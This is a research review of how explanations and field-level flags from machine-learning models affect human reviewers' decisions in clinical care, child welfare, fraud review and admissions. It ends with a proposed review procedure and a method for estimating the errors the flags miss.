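*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to using gradients to flag fields, and it tested attributions from a real model. The researchers trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Its input was a table of 55 fields, such as vital signs and laboratory results, recorded at various times. The researchers scored every value with integrated gradients, using the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases as the reference record.

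They showed five high-risk cases to 39 nurses and physicians from two US health systems. For each case, participants looked at a table of 13 fields and ranked the five that best indicated that the patient was in danger. They then saw three explanations in random order and could change their ranking after each one:

- An attribution explanation showed the highest-scoring values from integrated gradients.
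- A counterfactual explanation showed which fields would have to change, and how, for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold.
- A rule-based explanation listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high, such as a heart rate above 92 together with a respiratory rate above 20.

Attributions had the most influence. On average, participants changed the rank of 0.81 fields after seeing an attribution, compared with 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals. They also rated attributions highest for trust and for understanding the model. Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred to see only the few most important fields instead of all of them, which is encouraging for flagging fields for review.

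Gradient-based attributions can change how clinicians rank the importance of fields, though usually by less than one place in a list of five. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the new rankings were better. An expert also considered every case high-risk, so participants never had to reject a false alarm.

This study came close to testing field flags. The researchers took real patient records and altered 10% of the time points in 10% of the fields, always in the direction that raised the predicted risk. These changes resembled the planted errors in a test of error detection, but the researchers asked participants to rank signs of danger, not to say which values looked wrong. A trial that also asked which values looked wrong, and compared flagged with unflagged records, would provide much of the missing evidence.

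### Heatmaps on scans

Studies of medical images provide more evidence about gradient-based explanations, but a heatmap is less like a field flag because it marks a region that may contain several findings, rather than one value that someone can verify.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how biased models affect clinicians' diagnoses. They gave 457 US clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with heatmaps lowered it by 9.1. These heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned clinicians,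 but the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. With sound models, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them.

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons tested SmoothGrad, the averaged gradient described earlier. It is one of 51 studies in a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. The surgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and it amounts to seven of 875 readings if every surgeon read every scan. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the maps, 31% changed for the worse. Because the surgeons saw the maps last, the small gain may have come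 only from looking at the scans again.

The review shows how easily a benefit from AI can pass for a benefit from explanations. It counts the neurosurgeon study as a positive result for decision-making, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction, before the surgeons saw any map. Its totals for decisions therefore need some caution:

| What researchers measured | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
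|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Explanations have good results on measures of clinicians' opinions and poor results on measures of safety, although six studies is very little evidence. The research is also weak. About two thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of all the studies at high risk of bias.

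Several of the stronger studies in the review are discouraging for heatmaps. In one hospital emergency department, 45 physicians used an accurate model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work on COVID-19 X-rays, and their diagnoses did not change. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The review left this experiment out of its main analysis because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

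One exception is a second study in live clinical settings, at three centres, which reported significantly better diagnoses. Explanations that show similar past cases also did better than heatmaps, and in one study of 16 clinicians they raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think through the alternatives, whereas they can look at a highlighted region passively. If they are right, highlighting a field may not help much unless the reviewer can also compare it with something, such as the patient's previous reading.

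### Clinicians who gained

The most favourable recent study on tabular records, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), describes AICare, a system that several Chinese hospital departments use to assess kidney patients' risk of death and the risk of preterm birth. Its screen charts a patient's risk over time and lists the recorded fields in order of importance. Clicking on a field adds its history to the chart. The importance scores come from attention weights rather than gradients. A language model also writes a short summary.

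Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. With AICare, they reported significantly less mental workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, and took about the same time per case. They rated the list of fields 81 out of 100 for usefulness.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Zhu and colleagues could compare it only for eight nephrology clinicians, who each judged five cases with AICare and five without. They were right in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference well within chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct answers out of 25 to 20 with AICare, while the three juniors fell from 11 out of 15 to 9. Neither difference was significant.

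In screen recordings, the seniors also inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the juniors and switched more between past trends and current values. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as testing the model's logic and the juniors as using the display to structure their own analysis. This is plausible, but only three juniors had usable recordings. The study also compared the complete system with no AI, so it can't show how much the list of fields contributed.

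*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably, but radiology experts did not improve significantly. The word "correct" is important, because people who have trouble judging an X-ray themselves are also likely to have trouble recognising bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin diagnoses in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with the AI when it was wrong.

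The same limit applies to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), in which 121 telehealth providers judged cases of sore throat from a short description and a photograph of the throat. They judged four cases using the Centor score, a simple checklist of symptoms, and four with AI advice. For some providers, the advice included bars showing how much each of four signs, such as pus and redness, had contributed to the prediction. Providers were more accurate with the AI than with the Centor score. However, the AI was right every time, and every group saw supporting information with its predictions, so the experiment shows that accurate advice helps but not what the bars added.

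Averages can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of the image with earlier images reduced it to 14.3, not a significant further improvement. Some participants did better with the explanations and others did worse, and their age, experience and attitude to AI did not predict who would benefit. A hospital that tests flags on a few volunteers could easily get a misleading average.

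### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often rank fields differently, which might worry clinicians. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. They showed the clinicians two patients for whom a model had correctly predicted deterioration, along with the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign, but in different positions.

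The participants were not much concerned, provided the alert was accurate. This makes sense for someone whose main task is to reach a deteriorating patient. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations and when first deciding whether to trust a system. They expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with it.

On a real ward, though, nobody knows whether an alert is correct when it appears. If a wrong entry caused the alert, the choice of explanation method could determine whether the nurse checks that entry or three others. Disagreement between methods therefore matters more when flagging fields for review than when explaining an alert that everyone accepts. Rahman and colleagues did not include a false alert, so their interviews don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of one.

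### Why ratings and performance diverge

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation poorly predict its effect on them. In the dosing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors considered the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the eye-tracking study, ratings did not match attention. Doctors gave explanations based on training examples the lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, but looked at them about six times as much as their size on the screen would predict, compared with about three times for feature importance. The examples contained more text, which may explain part of this difference.

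The ultrasound study is a counterexample, because participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. The correlation between their rating and the change in their error was −0.74. This may be because estimating a number from an image gives people a better sense of whether a hint is useful, but with ten participants the correlation could also be due to chance.

One reason for the usual mismatch is that people like explanations that agree with them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals, who strongly supported SHAP charts. One clinician said of the top-ranked blood test, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". A chart that confirms a first guess gives the reader little new information about the patient, but it can make the prediction more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

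Designers may strengthen this effect by choosing methods that produce plausible explanations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI advice on sepsis treatment, used boosted trees with SHAP because this combination gave simpler and more clinically sensible explanations than the alternatives tried. That is a reasonable way to make a display readable, but if a team selects for explanations that look sensible, clinicians can infer less from any one explanation looking sensible.

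Many studies also treat acceptance as success. According to *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with the result and a SHAP chart. Acceptance also correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability. Greater acceptance helps if the advice is right, but if it is wrong, the explanation that increases acceptance most does the most harm.

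*Which explanations do clinicians prefer* illustrates the risk in a small study, in which ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other methods of explaining an AI's predictions about COVID-19 hospital admissions. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases and followed the AI's prediction 86% of the time, even though the study deliberately included cases the AI got wrong.

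Ease of use can also mislead. The junior clinicians in the AICare study reported a significant drop in workload but gave slightly fewer correct answers. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern, but a good display may save some effort that clinicians would otherwise have spent checking. A hospital should therefore measure errors as well as workload.

People can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output and were often more confident in their understanding than their comprehension justified. With field flags, the most likely misunderstanding is to take a flag as evidence that the value is abnormal or wrong, when it only marks a value to which the model responds strongly. Asking reviewers whether the flags are clear would not detect this. A designer would have to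 ask them what a particular flag means and compare their answers with what the method measures.

### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) generalized these concerns in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Their main example is a heatmap on a chest X-ray from a patient with pneumonia. The highlighted region contains the infected part of the lung along with other features, such as part of the heart's outline. The doctor has to guess which of these features the model responded to. Doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves, so the map reassures them about a decision that may rest on something irrelevant.

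They conclude that current methods are unlikely to show whether an individual decision is sound. Nicolson and colleagues quote the alternative, "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models", which means testing the model's accuracy on data from its own hospital and from others. Doctors similarly prescribe many drugs because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands how.

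Validation measures average performance, so it cannot show a nurse that someone entered one patient's respiratory rate as 28 instead of 18. Supporters of explanations can fairly point this out, but an explanation would not reveal the error either, because it would look the same if 28 were correct. If anything, the explanation makes the alert more convincing, because fast breathing is a well-known sign of deterioration.

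Unlike a heatmap, a field-level highlight identifies a single value, so it is mostly clear what the model responded to, and a nurse can check the value against the patient. Whether she does may depend on how the hospital presents the highlight. If the screen gives "respiratory rate 28" as the reason for the alert, she may accept it and call the doctor, but if the screen prompts her to recount the breaths, she finds out within a minute whether the number is right.

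## Evidence from welfare, admissions and fraud review

Caseworkers can seldom check an entry as quickly as a nurse can count a patient's breaths again. Many also work from records that software has assembled from several databases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software of this kind malfunctioned while child-welfare hotline staff were using its output in real cases.

### Wrong inputs at a child-abuse hotline

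When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of administrative data items about a family into a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will enter care reaches 18, the tool labels the case "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

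Some database queries behind the tool wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, although some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit anyway. Staff were better at resisting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators accepted more than half of these underestimated families for services, compared with 15% of the others in that score range.

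When the displayed score was too high, staff showed a clear correction only at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency. When human error had distorted a recommended sentence, they tended to discount recommendations that were too high but accept ones that were too low for violent offences.

The tool displayed no field flags, no explanation and none of the values behind the score. It helped that the hotline staff had heard the call, could look up the correct values in the county's own records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may not have noticed the fault, however. A family with a long history may also be the subject of a more alarming call, and a worker who acted on the call would have compensated for the wrong score without knowing it was wrong. Some recalculated scores also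 differed because the records had changed since the call, so they are an imperfect guide to what the tool should have displayed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs could have helped staff spot the wrong zeros, but might also have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the original records. A flag on "previous referrals: 0" would at least have given staff one entry to compare with the database. But a software fault affects many records in the same way, so a weekly count of zeros in each field would probably have exposed it sooner than flags on individual cases.

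### Scores with and without reasons

Child-welfare screeners in Colorado have tried a display that does list the inputs. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with a county that was introducing a similar 1-to-20 score, based on a regression model with 461 fields. Their main screen listed the fields with their SHAP contributions and labelled them as "risk" or "protective" factors. Thirteen screeners used it on seven case descriptions and said it helped in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses. They said another screen, which let them change values and see how the score changed, helped in only 16.4%.

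It is unknown whether the list led to better decisions, because the field values were synthetic and had no real outcomes attached. The written case descriptions came from real referrals, and one comment mentioned discrepancies between the referral and the synthetic information in the tool. A list of inputs evidently lets a reader notice that an entry does not fit the case. In this study the mismatch reduced trust in the model, and Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's errors. Screeners tended to ignore a score altogether when they thought it was wrong.

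One screener objected that the list presented two parents' missing birth dates as strongly protective. The model may well have learned that pattern from past cases, so the listed contribution could be faithful to the model. But reviewers need to find missing birth dates, and labeling them "protective" discourages reviewers from looking.

A score can help without any explanation. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and for a random half of households they could also consult a score from 1 to 20. The score summarised the family's past contact with the authorities and did not reflect the new allegation. Workers knew what kind of data went into it but got no reasons for a particular score.

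Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Yet the teams did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together the family's history, which let them focus more on recent changes.

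This is encouraging for field flags because it suggests that a simple prompt can improve decisions even when reviewers do not follow it mechanically. The benefit seems to have depended on workers having information that the model lacked, so a reviewer who sees only the fields the model uses would have less to add.

Workers may also pay attention to a score only when it is extreme. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This could be a problem for flags that mark entries capable of changing the decision, because such flags cluster near the decision threshold. If the threshold lies in the middle of the range, the flags would appear mostly in cases where staff ignore the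 score.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Fraud review is closer to field flagging in format, since analysts read a transaction record and decide whether to let the transaction proceed. Two experiments at the same online retailer, with the same three professional analysts, led to different conclusions about explanations. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk transactions and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. In both experiments, the analysts saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then the data and score with a list of the six most influential fields, marked green if they lowered the score and red if they raised it.

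*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half of the transactions were fraudulent. Adding the score reduced accuracy from 62% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Adding explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%, so they seemed to reverse most of the loss caused by the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random fields and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

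The new experiment also measured money. If $R$ is the value of legitimate transactions that analysts rejected, $A$ the value of fraudulent ones they approved, and $V$ the value of all legitimate transactions, the share of possible revenue lost is

$$\frac{0.8R+3A}{4V}$$

The calculation in [4] counts each sale together with the customer's expected future purchases, which are worth three times as much as the sale. Rejecting a legitimate \$100 order costs \$80 on average, because the customer may pay another way and usually comes back. Approving a fraudulent one costs \$300, including penalties from card processors and the risk of attracting more fraud. Suppose 100 transactions of equal value include 15 frauds, and analysts miss half of the frauds and reject 12% of the legitimate orders. The merchant then loses about 9% of possible revenue, and nearly three quarters of that loss comes from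 missed fraud.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
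| With random fields | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant fields | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, mainly because they rejected fewer legitimate orders and escalated fewer cases. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality, and they slowed analysts down. Lists of random fields did about as well as real explanations. Accuracy was a poor measure, because an analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition.

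The realistic fraud rate probably accounts for much of the change. Analysts who expect most transactions to be legitimate will approve most of them, which produces many errors in a sample that is half fraudulent, whatever information they are shown. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we cannot tell which change mattered most. The earlier evidence for a benefit was also weak. The 51% in the 2021 experiment came from only 200 transactions, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and none of the explanations was significantly better than the score alone.

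Both experiments had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order. In the 2022 experiment, the sham explanations came last, and the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists by then. Even so, sham explanations are a valuable control for any trial of field flags. If reviewers do equally well when the software flags random fields, the scores behind the flags aren't helping them.

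Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest revenue loss, though the difference was not significant. In interviews, the analysts said the lists had helped them decide where to look, but suggested marking the important items in the transaction record itself so that they wouldn't have to scan all of it. They also wanted to know whether the highlighted information was accurate. Neither experiment gave them flags inside the record or an estimate of suspicion.

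### Admissions scores that made little difference

Reviewers can also disregard an aid completely. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US university that tested how admissions officers respond to a score. The Danish study of gradient-based saliency for student records included no admissions officers. In the US experiment, the researchers trained two models on past admissions decisions, one using a single year of data and the other using two. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. For each applicant, the software randomly chose which model's score to display, and officers did not know which model had produced it.

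Neither model was clearly better, so this design avoids knowingly giving anyone a worse score. It also isolates the effect of the displayed score. Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point.

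So few applicants get in that one percentage point would still be a considerable advantage, raising a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. The results for larger disagreements are erratic. When the scores differed by three points, officers admitted about 4.0% of applicants when the higher score was shown and 1.6% when the lower score was shown. When the scores differed by five points, the figures were about 0.4% and 4.7%. If officers were relying on the scores, the effect should grow with the gap instead of reversing, so these swings are probably due to chance.

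Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been small because officers gave the score little weight, or because they used it but allowed for some imprecision. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show whether having a score helped, because every application came with one. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and they also had essays and recommendation letters to read.

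If the same finding holds for field flags and reviewers barely respond to them, retraining a model would do little harm when it arbitrarily moves a flag from one field to another, but even good flags would rarely improve decisions. A trial would need to record whether reviewers opened the source document and whether they corrected anything, as well as their final decisions. Otherwise, researchers could not distinguish reviewers who checked the flagged entries and found them correct from those who never looked.

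People with less experience may respond differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about bias led to fairer parole decisions, but the explanations were produced by a random number generator, and the 48 participants were recruited through an online platform. The study is weak evidence of how parole officers would respond, because they know the work and are responsible for the result.

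### Which outputs reach a reviewer

A reviewer can respond only to the cases the system sends. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much which cases those are depends on technical choices a public body might consider minor. The language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics under eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Accuracy against human coders' labels was between 68.2% and 70.3% in every configuration.

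Yorke then applied one review rule to all of them, flagging any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and 83.6% of the unflagged ones were correct, compared with 69.6% overall. These figures imply that a little over half of the flagged outputs were wrong and that the rule caught about two thirds of all errors. When the model was prompted to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs and missed nearly all the errors.

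This happened partly because the software read the confidence score from one position in the model's text, which could come before the final answer when the model wrote out its reasoning. But an agency that switched to this prompt would have seen almost no change in accuracy while its review queue nearly emptied. The same could happen with field flags if an update changed the scale of the gradients.

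The routing was hypothetical, and Yorke did not observe any reviewers' decisions. The study therefore shows how many outputs a rule would send for review but not what reviewers would do with them. It also concerns whole outputs, not individual fields.

### How office work differs from the ward

Predictions are harder to check in welfare, admissions and fraud review than on a hospital ward, where a prediction of deterioration within 24 hours can be checked a day later. The Colorado model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and when workers decide not to investigate, the agency may never learn what happened. Grimon and Mills had to obtain hospital records from across the state to measure harm to these children. Admissions offices never see how rejected applicants would have done, and a retailer may not find out that an order it refused was genuine. Admissions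 also has no agreed correct decision, so Lee and colleagues measured whether scores changed decisions, not whether they improved them.

Missing outcomes are less of an obstacle to testing whether flags find wrong entries, because reviewers can check a wage figure against the pay stub regardless of what later happens to the household. An agency can therefore measure flag precision and recall within weeks by checking every entry in a sample of files, even if it will never know whether its risk predictions were right.

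Applicants and customers can often supply the correct value. A benefits office can ask about an unlikely rent figure, and senior fraud analysts contact customers to confirm doubtful purchases. A flag helps by giving the reviewer a specific question to ask. But people have more reason to correct an error that harms them than one that benefits them, so an agency that relies only on their answers will leave many errors in their favour uncorrected. Some people never get the chance to respond. In the Colorado county, many families whose cases workers closed without an investigation did not know that someone had reported them.

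Caseload pressure affects both settings, but many agencies also have a fixed number of places or investigations to allocate. In Allegheny County, staff investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the county adopted the tool, although the mix of cases changed. When the number is fixed, correcting one family's record can change what happens to another family, and an unnecessary check takes time from someone else's case. Colorado screening teams spend five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details. Fraud reviews average under a minute and a half, so even a one-minute check of a flagged field would roughly double the time for many transactions.

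Pressure also varies over time. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) examined how often caseworkers in homeless services overrode the official recommendation about whom to help. They did so more often when people had recently moved out of scarce housing, and less often when services were congested. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staff might likewise follow up field flags more often when they have room to act on what they find. If so, a trial during a quiet month could overstate how many flags staff will check during a busy one.

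## Showing flags and organising the review

A flag on one field can also make reviewers less careful with the others. Most of the evidence for this comes from visual search, where researchers can count how often people miss something the software did not mark.

### What people miss when something else is marked

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, asked people to find military targets hidden in simulated terrain while a display pointed to some of them. The cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Yeh and Wickens (2001) found the same trade-off in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, where they also varied the reliability of the cues.

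Two mammography studies measured the effect on trained readers. In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-Assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, Zheng, Ganott and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no marks. In the other four, software marked 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks became less accurate, performance fell, and the radiologists missed more of the unmarked abnormalities.

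*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used cases on which the detection software often failed. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the software's output was wrong for half of those. Readers with the software recognised 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with 46% for readers without it. Differences between the two groups of readers may explain some of the gap.

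Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers. In one experiment, marks showed where a target might be, and observers did better overall but missed more unmarked targets. In the other, marks gave information about what an item was and had no clear benefit or harm. Observers with marks looked at less of the image in both experiments.

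*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in routine screening. The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software detected a smaller share of cancers when using it. The comparison was observational and does not show whether the software had failed to mark the cancers they missed.

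A record with 20 fields is much easier to scan than a mammogram, so reviewers will probably see the unflagged values. But finding an error usually means opening a document or asking someone, and reviewers may skip that step for those values. Gradient flags may also be less accurate than the marks in these studies. Zheng and colleagues' least sensitive software marked half of the abnormalities, whereas the method in the earlier example flagged 30% of the errors, even though it was twice as good as chance.

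In *Framing the Fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection Aids Cancer Detection* (2023), Kunar and Watson found that a mild warning about the detection software's mistakes made no difference, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance. A review screen could therefore warn reviewers that most errors found in the last audit were in unflagged fields, if that is true. It should not put a green tick beside these fields.

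The usefulness of highlights also depends on what they measure. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code in three forms: with no highlights, with highlights on the text to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and with highlights on the text a programmer was most likely to edit. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes with the likely-edit highlights, while the low-probability highlights were no better than none. A gradient resembles the low-probability highlights because it describes the model, whereas an estimate of how suspicious an entry is is closer to predicting that someone will need to change it.

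### A review procedure

The following procedure is designed to get flagged values checked without steering the reviewer away from everything else:

1. The reviewer reads the record without flags and notes a first judgement, including any value that looks wrong. This gives every field some attention and later shows what the flags changed.
2. The software shows the flags, each with its reason and the source document. The reviewer then knows what to check and doesn't have to search for the evidence.
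3. The reviewer compares each flagged value with its source and records it as confirmed, corrected or impossible to check. A single "dismiss" button would hide the difference between a correct value and one that nobody checked.
4. After any correction, the software reruns the model and recalculates the flags, because both may have changed.
5. The reviewer makes the decision and can overrule the model.
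6. A second person checks a random sample of unflagged fields, which is the only way to find out how many errors the flags miss.

The wording of a flag should describe the check, as in "Heart rate 190, previous reading 92: recount the pulse".

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system for diabetes screening with a similar layout. An AI model writes a report on each patient, and software checks it against the record. If the report describes blood glucose as rising but the record shows it as stable, a panel opens with the two statements side by side and buttons to accept or override. The original records appear below, taken directly from the database.

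When every check passes, the panel stays closed under a heading such as "Verified", which would be risky for field flags. The checks compare the report with the database and the guidelines it cites, so a wrong laboratory value in the database could pass them all. A reviewer who reads "Verified" may not realise that nobody has checked the value itself.

The flags need recalculating after a correction because the correction can produce new ones. When a nurse corrects the invented patient's heart rate from 190 to 90, three fields that were below a review threshold rise above it. The new output should appear only after the nurse has entered the correction, so that nobody tries different values until the result looks right.

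### Does the extra effort help?

Asking for a first judgement deliberately slows people down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to click to see it and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

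The results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

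Making a first judgement can help reviewers resist the model's mistakes, but it can also make them stick to their own. One precaution is to ask reviewers at first only which values look doubtful and how worried they are, and to leave the final decision until after the checks. The software can also send a case to a colleague automatically if the reviewer's decision still differs from the model's output. There is no direct evidence from field flags that either precaution works. On a ward, a nurse who receives an urgent alert should go to the patient first and fill in the form afterwards.

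Reviewers cannot realistically check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports four workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as looking for the AI's known weaknesses and checking that borderline cases were graded fairly. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a good reason to let software choose the random sample.

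### Estimating the errors the flags miss

In the earlier example, 1,000 cases contain 20,000 fields, of which 17,000 have no flag. Suppose a second person checks 500 of these at random and finds five errors. The estimated number of errors in all the unflagged fields is

$$17{,}000\times\frac{5}{500}=170$$

An estimate based on five errors is imprecise. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%, so the unflagged fields could contain about 55 to 395 errors. If reviewers found 60 errors in the flagged fields, flag recall would be about 26%, with a range of 13% to 52%. An agency could conclude little more than that the flags probably miss a large share of the errors.

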